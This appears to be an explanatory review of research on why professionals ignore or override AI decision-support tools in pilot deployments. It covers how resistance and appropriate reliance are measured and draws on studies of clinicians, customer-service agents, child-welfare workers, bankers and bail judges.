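# Why professionals resist AI recommendations in pilot deployments, and what reduces that resistance

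## Decision-support pilots and how resistance is measured

Decision-support AI recommends decisions, makes predictions or raises warnings, but leaves the final say to a person. Organisations usually try such a tool on a small scale first, and they often find that staff do not open it, ignore it or overrule it. Resistance is the common name for these behaviours. The term does not imply that the staff are wrong, since it also covers a nurse who dismisses a false alarm.

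The tools vary widely across professions. In medicine, *Clinical Trial Notifications Triggered by Artificial Intelligence–Detected Cancer Progression* reports a trial in which software looked for signs that a patient's cancer was progressing and emailed the patient's physician, who decided what to do. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, give the example of judges who consult an AI-based risk assessment when deciding on bail. In retail, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, studied an assistant for staff who handle complaints by chat on Taobao, Alibaba's main shopping platform. The assistant proposes a diagnosis of the customer's problem, such as a question about a pending exchange, and a next step, such as speeding up the exchange. Staff can send the text with one click, edit it first, or ignore it.

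### How a pilot differs from routine use

A pilot is a limited, time-bound deployment in real work that should inform a decision on wider use. Its usage figures are an imperfect guide to routine use, as a pilot at one Brussels hospital illustrates. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes a chat assistant inside the hospital's patient-record system. Physicians mostly used it to summarise and search records, but in a quarter of conversations they asked it for possible diagnoses.

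Twenty-eight senior physicians tried the assistant for a month after a brief training session. The integration was unfinished. In the first week the launch icon was missing for some patients, and the assistant sometimes failed to fetch documents. It could read only the hospital's own clinical documents until the last week, when the team switched on the remaining sources. Even so, 18 of the 28 used it every day, while five gave up after a first look.

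The hospital then opened the assistant to all its physicians, nurses and students. Over about five months, 1,028 people used it, 55% of them at least weekly. In the pilot, almost two thirds had used it daily. Griot and colleagues suspect that the volunteers' curiosity and technical enthusiasm partly explain the pilot's high figure. Visible early faults lower usage in a pilot, while keen volunteers and extra support raise it, and these effects may not cancel out.

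Pilots also tend to run alongside the old process. The Taobao agents kept their existing sidebar, with the customer's order history and a searchable library of standard replies, and the AI suggestions appeared in an additional message box. Agents could finish every chat without looking at the box. In other pilots, staff have to do the job both ways, which takes extra time and gives them a reason to drop the new process regardless of how good its advice is.

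Measured use also depends on how long a pilot runs. In early 2024, Alibaba gave 2,895 agents access to the assistant for four weeks and kept 3,045 others without it as a comparison. All of them had been in the job for less than a year. Average daily use rose over the four weeks, which fits with agents getting used to the tool. A one-week pilot with the same agents and software would have recorded lower use.

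Before a pilot, some organisations run the tool in shadow mode, also known as a silent trial, in which it processes live cases and the organisation logs its output without showing it to staff. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a deployment in the British health service that began this way. Radiologists could not see the software's output, and the evaluators reviewed it afterwards. A deployment in Kenyan clinics used shadow mode for its comparison group. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports on a review that found no formal guidelines for silent trials and wide variation in how researchers run them, including some trials whose measures were of no clinical use.

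*High Time for Pathology AI* sets out what a silent trial can establish: accuracy on incoming cases, technical reliability, speed, and whether the tool copes with local data. A silent trial cannot directly show whether the tool reduces workload or reporting time. It also cannot measure resistance, because professionals do not receive the tool's advice. But it does produce a record of what professionals decide on their own alongside what the tool would have advised, which a later pilot will need.

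### What a low usage figure can hide

On an average day, a Taobao agent with access used an AI suggestion in about 29% of chats. Nearly 18% of the agents never used one during the four weeks, and 6% used one in every chat. Ni and colleagues could tell from their data whether an agent sent a suggestion unchanged or edited it first. Everything else counted as no use.

"No use" can mean that the person never saw the advice, had it on the screen but didn't read it, read it and rejected it, or found it sensible but couldn't act on it.

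With the launch icon missing in Brussels, the advice never reached the user. The cancer notifications show how hard it is to tell unread advice from rejected advice. The system sent 2,136 emails to 151 physicians, each with a short survey, and the physicians returned 254 surveys (12%). In 71% of the returned surveys, the physician agreed that the patient was likely to change treatment soon. In another 11% the patient had already changed treatment, and in only 17% did the physician disagree. No physician opted out of the emails. Physicians who reply to surveys may well be more favorable to the system, so the true rate of disagreement could be higher. But an unreturned survey doesn't show that the physician rejected the advice, because some physicians may have read the email, acted on it and skipped the survey.

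The 44 disagreements also include the last behaviour. In three of them the patient appeared too ill to start a new treatment, so the advice would have had no effect even if the software was right about the cancer. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety* found the same problem on a larger scale. The tools with real clinical benefit linked their output to one specific action the recipient could take at once, such as an anaesthetist's response to a warning of low blood pressure. Results were more mixed for tools that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, whose warnings have to pass through several layers of staff before anyone acts.

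Each behaviour needs a different fix. A better launch button will not persuade a physician who has read the advice and thinks it is wrong, and if no one on the ward is free to respond, making the advice more accurate will not help.

Published figures often blur these distinctions. *Engaging Hospital Staff to Identify Levers for Adoption of Clinical Decision Support* cites earlier research that gives a single range for two behaviours, with clinicians having "ignored or overrode" between 49% and 96% of alerts. Separate figures are scarce. Of the 50 studies in *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains*, six reported how often clinicians used the tool (45% to 89% of eligible cases) and four reported how often they overrode its alerts (12% to 38%). The gap between 12–38% and 49–96% may come partly from differences in what the researchers counted.

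### Override rate, adherence and weight of advice

An override is a decision that departs from a recommendation the user has seen. The override rate is the number of overrides divided by the number of recommendations seen. Adherence means following a recommendation, fully or in part. When the choice is yes or no, the adherence rate and the override rate add up to 100%.

Partial adherence makes resistance harder to measure. On Taobao, full adherence was about 22% and partial adherence was 7%. The partial category included both agents who corrected one word of a suggestion and agents who rewrote the proposed remedy.

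People often agree with a tool because they had already reached the same view, so *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) also reports a "switch fraction", the share of initial disagreements in which the user switched to the system's answer. This comes closer to measuring influence, but it requires a record of what the user thought beforehand.

For numerical estimates, such as a sales forecast or a percentage risk, researchers use the weight of advice:

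weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Weight of advice measures how far a person moves from an initial estimate toward the advice, as a fraction of the gap between them. If a shop's buyer expects to sell 100 coats, the tool forecasts 140, and the buyer settles on 110, the weight of advice is 10/40, or 0.25. A value of 0 means the buyer kept the original estimate, and 1 means the buyer adopted the tool's figure. Logg, Minson and Moore used this measure in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019) and found that people often gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from a person. This is the opposite of algorithm aversion, in which people discount advice because an algorithm produced it.

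The formula can give meaningless results when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the tool recommends 101 and the buyer moves from 100 to 103, the weight is 3. If the tool recommends exactly 100, the formula divides by zero. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) takes a typical approach in its summary measure, keeping only the rounds in which advice and first estimate differ by at least five units and limiting the result to the range from 0 to 1. This is reasonable, though the limit also hides the occasional user who deliberately moves away from the advice. Averages can also mislead, because a mean of 0.5 could come from a staff who all compromise, or from one in which half never change their estimates and half copy the tool.

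All of these measures describe how much people rely on a tool. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that whether they rely on it appropriately is more complex to measure.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

Underreliance means rejecting correct recommendations, and overreliance means accepting wrong ones. One source of overreliance is automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own correct judgement. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct recommendations and rejecting wrong ones.

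The obvious way to measure it is to count how much correct advice people follow and how much wrong advice they turn down. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) separates its results in this way, and its participants overrode only about 40% of the wrong advice when it came without explanations. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, object that such a count mixes discernment with coincidence. If a doctor and a tool independently make the same wrong diagnosis, the tool has not misled anyone. They propose to leave out every case in which the user's first judgement matched the advice, and to compute two rates from the rest:

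- Errors repaired (in their terms, relative AI reliance): of the cases in which the user was at first wrong and the advice was correct, the share in which the user switched to the advice.
- Correct judgements kept (relative self-reliance): of the cases in which the user was at first right and the advice was wrong, the share in which the user held firm.

Both run from 0 to 100%, and a perfect user scores 100% on each.

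Researchers have not settled on these definitions. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten used the simpler count and ten used the two rates. When the user, the tool and the final decision are all wrong, the simpler count records overreliance, but the two rates exclude the case.

### Two professionals with the same override rate

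An example that extends one by Schoeffer and colleagues shows why the distinction matters. Two professionals, Ana and Ben, judge the same 100 yes-or-no cases, and in every case their first judgement disagrees with the tool's advice. The tool is right in 70 cases and the professionals are right in the other 30. Ana and Ben each override the tool 30 times.

Ana overrides exactly the 30 cases the tool gets wrong, and ends with 100 correct decisions. Ben picks his 30 at random. The tool is right 70% of the time, so about 49 of the 70 decisions in which he follows it are correct. He is right in 30% of his overrides, which adds about 9. His total is about 58, fewer than the 70 he would get by always following the tool.

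| | Overrides | Errors repaired | Correct judgements kept | Right out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30 | 70 of 70 (100%) | 30 of 30 (100%) | 100 |
| Ben | 30 | 49 of 70 (70%) | 9 of 30 (30%) | about 58 |
| Always follows | 0 | 70 of 70 (100%) | 0 of 30 (0%) | 70 |
| Always overrides | 100 | 0 of 70 (0%) | 30 of 30 (100%) | 30 |

Someone with worse judgement than Ben could override correct advice all 30 times, leaving only 40 correct decisions. If a manager knows only that staff override 30% of the recommendations in such cases, the number of correct decisions could be anywhere from 40 to 100. The manager therefore cannot tell from the override rate alone whether resistance is a problem, and pushing the rate down would help Ben and harm Ana.

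Some simple arithmetic helps here. Compared with always following the tool, each correct override gains one right decision and each wrong override loses one. Ben's 9 correct and 21 wrong overrides cost him 12 decisions, hence 58 instead of 70. In yes-or-no decisions, overriding pays when the professional is right in more than half of the overrides. (This treats all errors as equally costly. A clinic that fears a missed cancer far more than an unnecessary scan would set the bar elsewhere.)

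The two rates also show whether a user can tell good advice from bad. Ben switches to the tool's answer 70% of the time whether the tool is right or wrong, so he accepts 70% of its good advice and rejects 30% of its bad advice, which adds up to 100%. Anyone who cannot tell the two apart can be expected to total 100%, however often they switch. Ana's rates add up to 200% because she always switches when the tool is right and never when it is wrong.

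Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to spot fake hotel reviews, choosing the reviews so that half of the AI's advice was wrong. Participants who received advice without explanations corrected 30% of their errors and kept 72% of their correct judgements. They therefore switched about 30% of the time when the advice was right and about 28% of the time when it was wrong, which suggests that they barely distinguished good advice from bad. The researchers, however, read the 72% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. Participants' accuracy fell from 55.5% before the advice to 53.9% after it. They were recruited online and were not professionals, which is typical of the field. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices.

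### What a pilot has to log

To distinguish professionals like Ana from those like Ben, an organisation needs to record four things for each case: the professional's initial judgement, the advice, the final decision and the outcome. It should also log when the advice appeared and whether anyone opened it, and give staff a quick way to note that they could not act on it. Without this information, it cannot separate the four behaviours behind a low usage figure. Few organisations publish such data. In *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, only 13 records (4.7%) reported verified measures of workflow or process.

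The initial judgement is the entry most likely to be missing. As Schoeffer and colleagues point out, in many real settings nobody makes an independent decision before the AI gives its recommendation, and a person who has to commit to a first answer may cling to it afterwards. Recording a first judgement also takes time, which staff on a busy ward may not have. A pilot could ask for first judgements in only a random sample of cases. Failing that, it could run the tool in shadow mode, with its recommendations hidden from staff, to estimate how often staff and tool disagree and which is more often right, though this would not show how any one person responds to advice.

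Outcomes are also hard to measure. Pathologists often disagree about the same slide, so an evaluator may need a panel of experts, further laboratory tests or the patient's later course to decide who was right. As a proxy, Alibaba used whether the customer came back with the same problem within three days. In bail decisions, if a judge detains a defendant whom the tool rated as safe, nobody finds out what the defendant would have done if released.

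## Algorithm aversion and professional expertise

Whether resistance does harm depends first on whether the professional or the tool is right more often. Psychologists were comparing professionals with formulas long before AI. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey recount in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) that Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies in 1954 that compared human forecasts with those of formulas, on matters such as academic performance and parole violations. The formulas did better. Such a formula can be as simple as a weighted sum of test scores.

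Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Formulas were on average about 10% more accurate than clinical judgment, but they did substantially better in fewer than half the studies (33% to 47%, depending on the analysis). Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, describe the formula as almost always equal or superior. They compare two ways of combining the same data, so a professional who knows something missing from the data may have a sound reason to override the formula.

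Experts were sceptical of Meehl's formulas, which had outperformed them, and their scepticism became a standard story in the field. Logg and colleagues point out that this story rested on anecdotes and that nobody tested it for decades.

### The admissions experiment

Dietvorst and colleagues suspected that people turn against an algorithm after they see it make mistakes. In their first study, 361 people played the part of business school admissions officers. They read the files of real past applicants, with facts such as test scores, interview quality and work experience, and predicted how each had ranked among classmates. The ranking measured success by combining grades, the respect of fellow students, the prestige of the first employer and later career progress. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same facts.

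The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four conditions:

- Control: no practice.
- Human: the participant made 15 forecasts and saw the true result after each.
- Model: the participant saw 15 of the model's forecasts, with the true results.
- Model and human: the participant made 15 forecasts and saw the model's forecast and the true result alongside each.

Everyone then moved on to ten new applicants and could earn a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth. Before starting, they had to choose whether their own forecasts or the model's would count for all ten. The original article shows the results only as a chart, but *An example data analysis*, which reanalyzes the original data, gives the counts.

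| Condition | Chose the model | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 59 of 91 | 65% |
| Human | 57 of 90 | 63% |
| Model | 23 of 90 | 26% |
| Model and human | 21 of 90 | 23% |

Participants who had not seen the model perform mostly bet on it, but about three quarters of those who had seen it bet on themselves. The model's forecasts would have earned an average of $1.78, compared with $1.38 for the participants' own. Having seen the model lose doesn't explain this choice, because across all five studies in the article, 83% of the people who saw both sets of forecasts had seen the model do better.

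### Why the model's errors cost it more

Participants made larger errors than the model did, but they lost much less confidence in their own forecasts than in the model's. On a five-point scale, confidence in the model was about 3.1 among people who had not seen its forecasts and about 2.6 among those who had. Participants' confidence in their own forecasts was 2.7 without practice and 2.5 after it, a difference that could be due to chance. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence faster in an algorithm than in a human who makes the same mistake. Their example is a driver who dismisses a bad choice of route as a minor mistake but stops trusting a satnav that makes the same one.

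Other answers in the same studies suggest a reason. Participants thought humans were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. Someone who believes this will expect a person to learn from an error that the model would keep making.

Inflated expectations also contributed to the loss of confidence. In another of the studies, people predicted how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. Those with no experience of the task expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only six. People who had watched the model lowered their estimate to about 15, so some of the lost confidence was a reasonable correction. A vendor who oversells a tool before a pilot sets users up for the same disappointment.

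The size of the effect varies widely. Dietvorst and colleagues' airline study had 1,036 online participants. Among those who expected the model to predict perfectly more often than they would, 63% bet on it if they had not seen it perform and 55% if they had. This 8-point drop was much smaller than the one among the admissions officers. Watching the model made people less likely to choose it in all four studies that varied what they saw, but these results don't justify expecting a 40-point drop in every workplace.

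These participants were also not admissions officers. The laboratory samples averaged 21 to 24 years old, and the other participants came from an online marketplace for small jobs. They had to use all of the model's forecasts or none, whereas most professionals can decide case by case. A later experiment found that people were more willing to use the forecasts when they could adjust them even slightly.

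### Algorithm appreciation

Logg and colleagues instead gave people identical advice and changed only its label. In one experiment, 202 participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received the advice "163 pounds", and guessed again. The true weight was 164. People who believed the figure came from an algorithm moved 45% of the way towards it, and people who believed it came from other participants moved 30%. The same pattern appeared when people predicted the pop charts and when they predicted whether one stranger would find another attractive. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to guess the outcome of the attraction experiment, and on average the researchers expected participants to rely more on the advice labelled as coming from people.

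The two sets of results are more compatible than their titles suggest. Participants in the appreciation experiments had not seen the algorithm make a mistake, and most people in the admissions study who had not seen the model make one also chose it. Logg and colleagues reused the airline task and found that 88% of participants preferred the algorithm's estimate to another participant's, but only 66% preferred it to their own. Some apparent aversion to algorithms may therefore be a preference for one's own judgment.

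People can also appreciate algorithmic advice and still rely on it too little. In a further experiment, participants learned that the algorithm had averaged the estimates of 314 people. According to the researchers, participants should have replaced their own estimates with the algorithm's, but they moved about a third of the way toward it.

The last experiment compared 70 professionals who worked in US national security with 301 members of the public recruited online. Both groups estimated a weight and made three forecasts, about Tesla's sales, sanctions in response to a cyber attack, and the start of Britain's exit from the European Union. The lay participants gave more weight to advice from the algorithm than to advice from people. The professionals gave little weight to either, so strictly speaking this is not algorithm aversion.

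Logg and colleagues report that this made the professionals less accurate. The two groups were about equally accurate when the advice was labelled as human, but the lay group was more accurate when it was labelled as algorithmic. That finding rests on three forecasts, though, and the advice for one of them was badly wrong, giving a 12% chance of sanctions that were in fact imposed. The groups also differed in more than expertise. For instance, 67 of the 70 professionals were men. The experiment is decent evidence that experienced people take less advice, and weaker evidence about how much accuracy they lose as a result.

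### When people prefer AI to humans

Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, tried to reconcile the conflicting results with a meta-analysis of 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They propose that people prefer AI when it seems more capable than a human and the task does not seem to need a personal approach; otherwise, they prefer the human. To test this, coders rated each study's setting on both conditions, according to MIT Sloan.

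The results fit the proposal. Where both conditions held, Cohen's *d*, which expresses a difference between two averages in standard deviations, was 0.27 in favour of AI (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.37). Elsewhere it was −0.50 (−0.63 to −0.37), so aversion to AI was stronger than the preference for it. According to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), people tend to favour AI for detecting fraud and sorting large datasets, and to resist it in therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis.

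According to Jackson Lu, a co-author of the meta-analysis, people see themselves as unique and want a recruiter or doctor who recognises this. This explanation is about applicants and patients, so the meta-analysis does not support the conclusion that doctors will resist diagnostic AI because diagnosis is personal. A radiologist reading a stranger's scan may worry more about being wrong, slow or blamed.

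The analysis also measures whether people prefer humans or AI, but not whether that preference is sound. Preferring a human is sensible where the human is better, and the effect sizes do not separate these cases from those where the preference leads to worse decisions. A secondary result may be more useful for a pilot. Appreciation of AI was stronger in what people said than in what they did, so a staff survey before launch could overestimate use.

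### Experience as a help and a hindrance

Experience could make professionals rely on an AI tool more or less. It helps them spot the tool's mistakes, but it also makes them more confident that they don't need the tool. Allen and Choudhury, in *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience*, studied both effects in the IT department of a large Indian technology company.

The department's staff resolve help tickets, such as a request to restore access to a server. The company has more than 7,000 sets of instructions for recurring problems, and finding the right one can take half an hour. A new tool compared the text of a ticket with the instructions, listed the most likely matches, and carried out whichever one the employee picked. Its first suggestion was correct about 90% of the time.

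The company gave 154 volunteers an hour of training and then four hours to work. Each received about four tickets to solve by hand and nearly identical ones to solve with the tool. Overall, the tool made no clear difference to the share of tickets they resolved, but staff with moderate experience resolved significantly more with it. Those with ten or more years of experience did about equally well both ways, and those with three years or less did worse with the tool.

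The least and most experienced staff both tended to reject correct suggestions, apparently for different reasons. Allen and Choudhury judged a ticket's difficulty by how long colleagues at the same level took to solve it. The newest staff gave up on tickets that took colleagues about nine minutes longer than the ones they attempted, while the tickets that veterans gave up on were no harder than the rest. Among tickets that people attempted with the tool, success rose with experience, so veterans seem to have been the most able to use it but unwilling to.

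In interviews, veterans said that the tool showed only a short label for each solution, too little to judge it by, and that a wrong command could bring down an important server. They also felt more accountable for the consequences than junior colleagues did. These worries were reasonable. The organisers had made sure that the right solution was always on the list, so every rejection of the whole list counted as a failure, but the staff did not know this. Some caution is useful in daily work, where the instructions cover only about 90% of tickets.

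Allen and Choudhury could not assign experience at random, and staff at different grades received different tickets. They found the same rise and fall within the middle grade alone, so differences in tickets between grades are unlikely to explain the pattern. They acknowledge that their evidence on motives is more tentative.

### Endoscopists and correct advice

A medical study may show the same reluctance among experts. Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, analysed a trial in which 22 endoscopists judged videos of Barrett's oesophagus with and without AI. The condition is a change in the lining of the gullet that can develop into cancer, and early tumours are hard to see. In nearly 16% of decisions, the endoscopist's final judgement was wrong even though the AI was right. Roser and colleagues write that experienced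 examiners in particular were reluctant to trust the AI, and suggest algorithm aversion as a possible cause.

Their own counts only weakly support the part about experience. The table below regroups them and adds the two rates from the previous section.

| | Experts (4 people) | Non-experts (18 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong despite correct AI | 46 of 240 (19%) | 119 of 640 (19%) |
| Errors repaired | 16 of 57 (28%) | 70 of 183 (38%) |
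| Correct judgements kept | 13 of 18 (72%) | 37 of 52 (71%) |

(The 16% becomes 19% here because the first row leaves out the decisions in which the AI was wrong.)

Experts and non-experts ended up wrong equally often when the AI was right. Experts corrected fewer of their errors but made slightly fewer to begin with. The significant difference that Roser and colleagues report is in the decisions people changed when the AI was right. A larger share of the experts' changes went from a right answer to a wrong one, but there were only five such changes among experts and six among non-experts. It is hard to see aversion in such small numbers. An examiner who was right, saw the AI agree, and then switched to a wrong answer may have judged the video differently on a second viewing.

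More worryingly, the experts' two rates add up to about 100%, the total expected from switching at random, and the non-experts' add up to only about 109%. The experts' total could easily be far off, because there were four experts and one cell had 18 cases. Still, these results don't suggest that experience helped these endoscopists spot the AI's mistakes.

By the same counts, the endoscopists were right in 69% of decisions without AI and 74% with it, while the AI was right in 85%. Roser and colleagues estimate that blindly trusting the AI would have added about 16 percentage points, but this leaves out the 55 decisions in which the endoscopist was right and the AI wrong. Including those, the net gain would have been about 11 points. That is still a large gain, but the endoscopists were watching videos and could not move the camera or examine the patient, so the figure may not carry over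 to a clinic.

### Low opinion, dislike or self-reliance

People might reject an algorithm because they think it is inaccurate, or because they dislike taking advice from a machine however accurate it is. The distinction matters for a pilot, since evidence of accuracy could correct a mistaken belief but would do little about a dislike. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, sets out a way to separate the two. In simplified form:

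aversion = *w* × (believed human ability − believed AI ability) + (dislike of AI − dislike of humans)

The weight *w* lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks as the quality of the work becomes easier to see. When an answer is easy to check, beliefs about who produced it hardly matter and the first term approaches zero, so any remaining aversion must come from dislike.

Antoniou tested this online with 349 people in the UK, who judged whether five answers to economic questions were correct. Some questions had a clear mathematical answer and others called for judgement. Some participants read that the answers came from economists, others read that they came from AI chatbots, and a control group was given no source. On a scale from −5 to +5, the economists' score was 0.26 points higher on the questions of judgement and 0.12 points lower on the mathematical ones, but neither difference was statistically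 significant.

The experiment found no aversion, so it could not identify the source of aversion. Antoniou calculated that it had only about a 52% chance of detecting a small-to-moderate effect, so it is weak evidence that aversion is absent. The participants were also judging other people's answers and had no first answer of their own to defend.

In professional work, the alternative to the algorithm is usually the professional's own judgement, which may be the most important difference from experiments where the alternative is someone else's. In the airline task, fewer people chose the algorithm when the alternative was their own estimate, although confidence in the algorithm was about the same. In the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human forecaster still bet on the human, who was usually themselves. The national security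 professionals discounted advice from people as well as from the algorithm. Attachment to one's own judgement explains these results better than a low opinion of the algorithm or a dislike of machines.

The endoscopists also fit this account. The experts among them rated the system's usability as excellent. In interviews, examiners often could give no specific reason for disregarding the AI except that it "did not feel right". Of the 16 who completed a survey, 14 recommended AI for inexperienced examiners in hospitals, but only nine recommended it for Barrett's experts. Many professionals may think a tool is good but meant for other people.

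During a pilot, an organisation could easily check whether staff resist AI in particular or advice in general by recording how they respond to a second opinion from a colleague. If they reject colleagues' opinions as often as the AI's recommendations, the resistance is not specific to AI, and a better algorithm may do little to reduce it.

### Whether aversion fades with use

Dietvorst and colleagues measured a single choice, made shortly after people had watched the model err. A pilot lasts weeks or months, so confidence might recover during it. *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?* (2023) reports an online experiment in which 87 people made a series of forecasts with advice from a generally good source that sometimes failed. The researchers found no aversion immediately after bad advice, and their estimates suggested that appreciation of the advice grew over time. This is encouraging,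 but the sample is small for an effect of this kind.

Field evidence is limited. Allen and Choudhury found no sign that some staff came to trust or master the tool faster than others, but four hours is hardly enough time for either to develop. The rise in use on Taobao could reflect growing trust or only familiarity with the interface.

Recovery in an experiment also may not carry over to a workplace. Participants keep receiving the algorithm's advice, so they see it get things right again. A nurse or a buyer who stops opening the tool after a bad week doesn't see its later successes, and so has no reason to change their mind.

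## When overriding the tool is right

The argument that professionals make a mistake when they reject a more accurate tool has four premises:

1. The tool is more accurate than the professional on average.
2. That average holds for the case at hand.
3. The professional knows nothing relevant that the tool lacks.
4. The tool and the professional pursue the same goal.

If all four hold, each override lowers the expected number of good decisions, so the professional should follow the tool. Any of them can fail in real work, so some overrides are right. However, the field evidence on whether the overrides staff actually make are right is mostly discouraging.

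### Testing the premises

Formulas have matched or beaten experts often enough that it is reasonable to start by assuming a tool is better, but an organisation still has to test that assumption on its own cases, and keep testing it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that displayed wrong scores for some families while staff were using it, because database queries returned zeros instead of the real values.

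A tool can also be better overall but worse on a group of cases that a professional can recognise. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) reports that its AI gave the correct main diagnosis for 95 of 100 test ear images. The study left out images on which two specialists disagreed, as well as ears with no abnormality. A doctor looking at an ambiguous or healthy eardrum can't assume that the 95% applies.

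The best-known reason to overrule a formula is private information, meaning facts about a case that the professional knows and the tool does not. Paul Meehl, whose 1954 review favoured formulas over experts, gave the example of an equation that predicts a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema this evening. If the family doctor then mentions that the professor has just broken a leg, it makes sense to disregard the equation. It does not account for broken legs and could hardly do so, since so few people in its data would have had one.

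Most private information is much weaker evidence than a broken leg. Anyone can verify the fracture, its effect on cinema-going is large, and the direction of that effect is clear. A recruiter's feeling that a candidate would fit in has none of these features. The example shows that an override can be right, but it doesn't justify overriding on a vague impression.

Finally, the tool may predict something narrower than what the professional has to decide. The Allegheny tool estimates how likely a child is to enter care or to be the subject of another report. Staff who take the calls must also consider what the caller alleges, whether anyone has investigated the family recently, and what resources the agency has. As De-Arteaga and colleagues point out, a worker can trust the score and still have good reason to depart from it. A difference in goals can also make overrides worse, as when a manager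 ignores a hiring test to employ a friend.

### A few good overrides and many bad ones

Even a professional with excellent information the tool lacks can do worse than the tool by overriding it too often. Suppose a tool is right in 800 of 1,000 cases. It is wrong in all 50 cases that carry a cue the professional can see, like the broken leg. A professional who overrides only those 50, and gets 45 of them right, makes 845 correct decisions.

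Now suppose the same professional also sets the tool aside in 200 other cases, in effect picked at random, and decides them with 60% accuracy. Without the 50 special cases, the tool is right in 800 of 950, or about 84%, so it would have got about 168 of the 200 right. The professional gets 120 right. This costs about 48 correct decisions and brings the total down to about 797, slightly below what the tool achieves alone. (Some of the 200 decisions will happen to match the tool's advice. If the professional reversed a yes-or-no recommendation every time, only about 32 of the 200 would be right.)

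The professional may never notice the problem. Of the 250 decisions made without the tool, 165 were right, including 45 that the tool would certainly have got wrong. At these rates, about 186 unnecessary interventions would cancel the whole benefit of the cue.

### Child-welfare workers and wrong scores

The fault in Allegheny County let De-Arteaga and colleagues study how call workers responded to incorrect scores, an experiment no one could ethically set up. These workers decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. The tool scores each report from 1 to 20 and flags those with the highest risk of a child entering care for "mandatory" investigation, although a worker can still close a flagged report with a supervisor's approval. The researchers recalculated the scores with the right data and compared them with the scores workers had seen.

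Workers investigated 66% of all flagged reports but only 57% of those the tool had flagged by mistake. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest. These seem to have been good decisions, because of the reports they investigated in that range, more than half of those that should have scored higher led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others.

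Staff did respond to the tool. After its launch, they investigated 71% of the reports that deserved a flag, up from 58%. Some of the apparent error-spotting could still be inattention, since a worker who never looked at the score would also appear to correct its mistakes, and a retrospective study can't separate the two. The workers also followed more than half of the mistaken flags, although some of those families may have needed a visit for other reasons.

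De-Arteaga and colleagues offer plausible reasons for the workers' success. The workers had heard the call, could look up the correct records in the county's data system, and had learned to do the job before the tool existed. The researchers ask whether staff who start after the launch would do as well. If not, a pilot could give too favourable a picture, because its staff usually learned the job without the tool.

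### Bankers with the same information as the AI

In a later experiment, professionals had the final say but no information that the AI lacked. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, asked 27 bankers at a large German savings bank whether customers should invest in certain personal loans. Each banker judged ten loans, once before and once after seeing the AI's estimate of the risk of default. The AI had learned from about a million past loans. The bankers and the AI had the same seven facts about each loan, such as its size, its purpose and the borrower's income.

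The bankers' final recommendation matched the AI's in 70% of cases. Their accuracy was 3 percentage points lower than the AI's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Because the recommendations were yes or no, these figures imply that the bankers were right in roughly 45% of the cases in which they departed from the AI. (They saw its risk estimate but not its recommendation, so these were not overrides in the strict sense.)

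The result is evidence against the fear that experts will make an AI's advice worse whenever they can change it. It is weak evidence that their changes improve the advice, and with only 24 different loans, the experiment could have missed a modest effect in either direction. In a second stage, customers followed advice more closely when a banker had worked on it with the AI than when it came from the AI alone, and they were financially better off as a result.

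### Bail judges

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found much worse results in the bail court of a large US city. It analysed 37,855 cases from 2016 to 2020, in which 62 judges decided whether to release defendants before trial. An algorithm predicted whether each defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again, and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release, 54% of its recommendations to detain, and 18% overall.

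To evaluate the overrides, the researchers needed to know what detained defendants would have done if released. The court assigns judges to cases more or less at random, so all judges see similar defendants, and some judges release nearly everyone below a given risk score. From the trend across judges, the researchers estimated how much misconduct there would be if a judge released everyone below that score. They could then compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, which is necessary because a lenient judge will see more misconduct than a strict one, even if both are equally good at judging which defendants are riskier.

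On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, including nearly 70% who did no better than if they had picked the defendants to release at random. The remaining 10% outperformed the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues' 2025 journal version of the study reports the same split.

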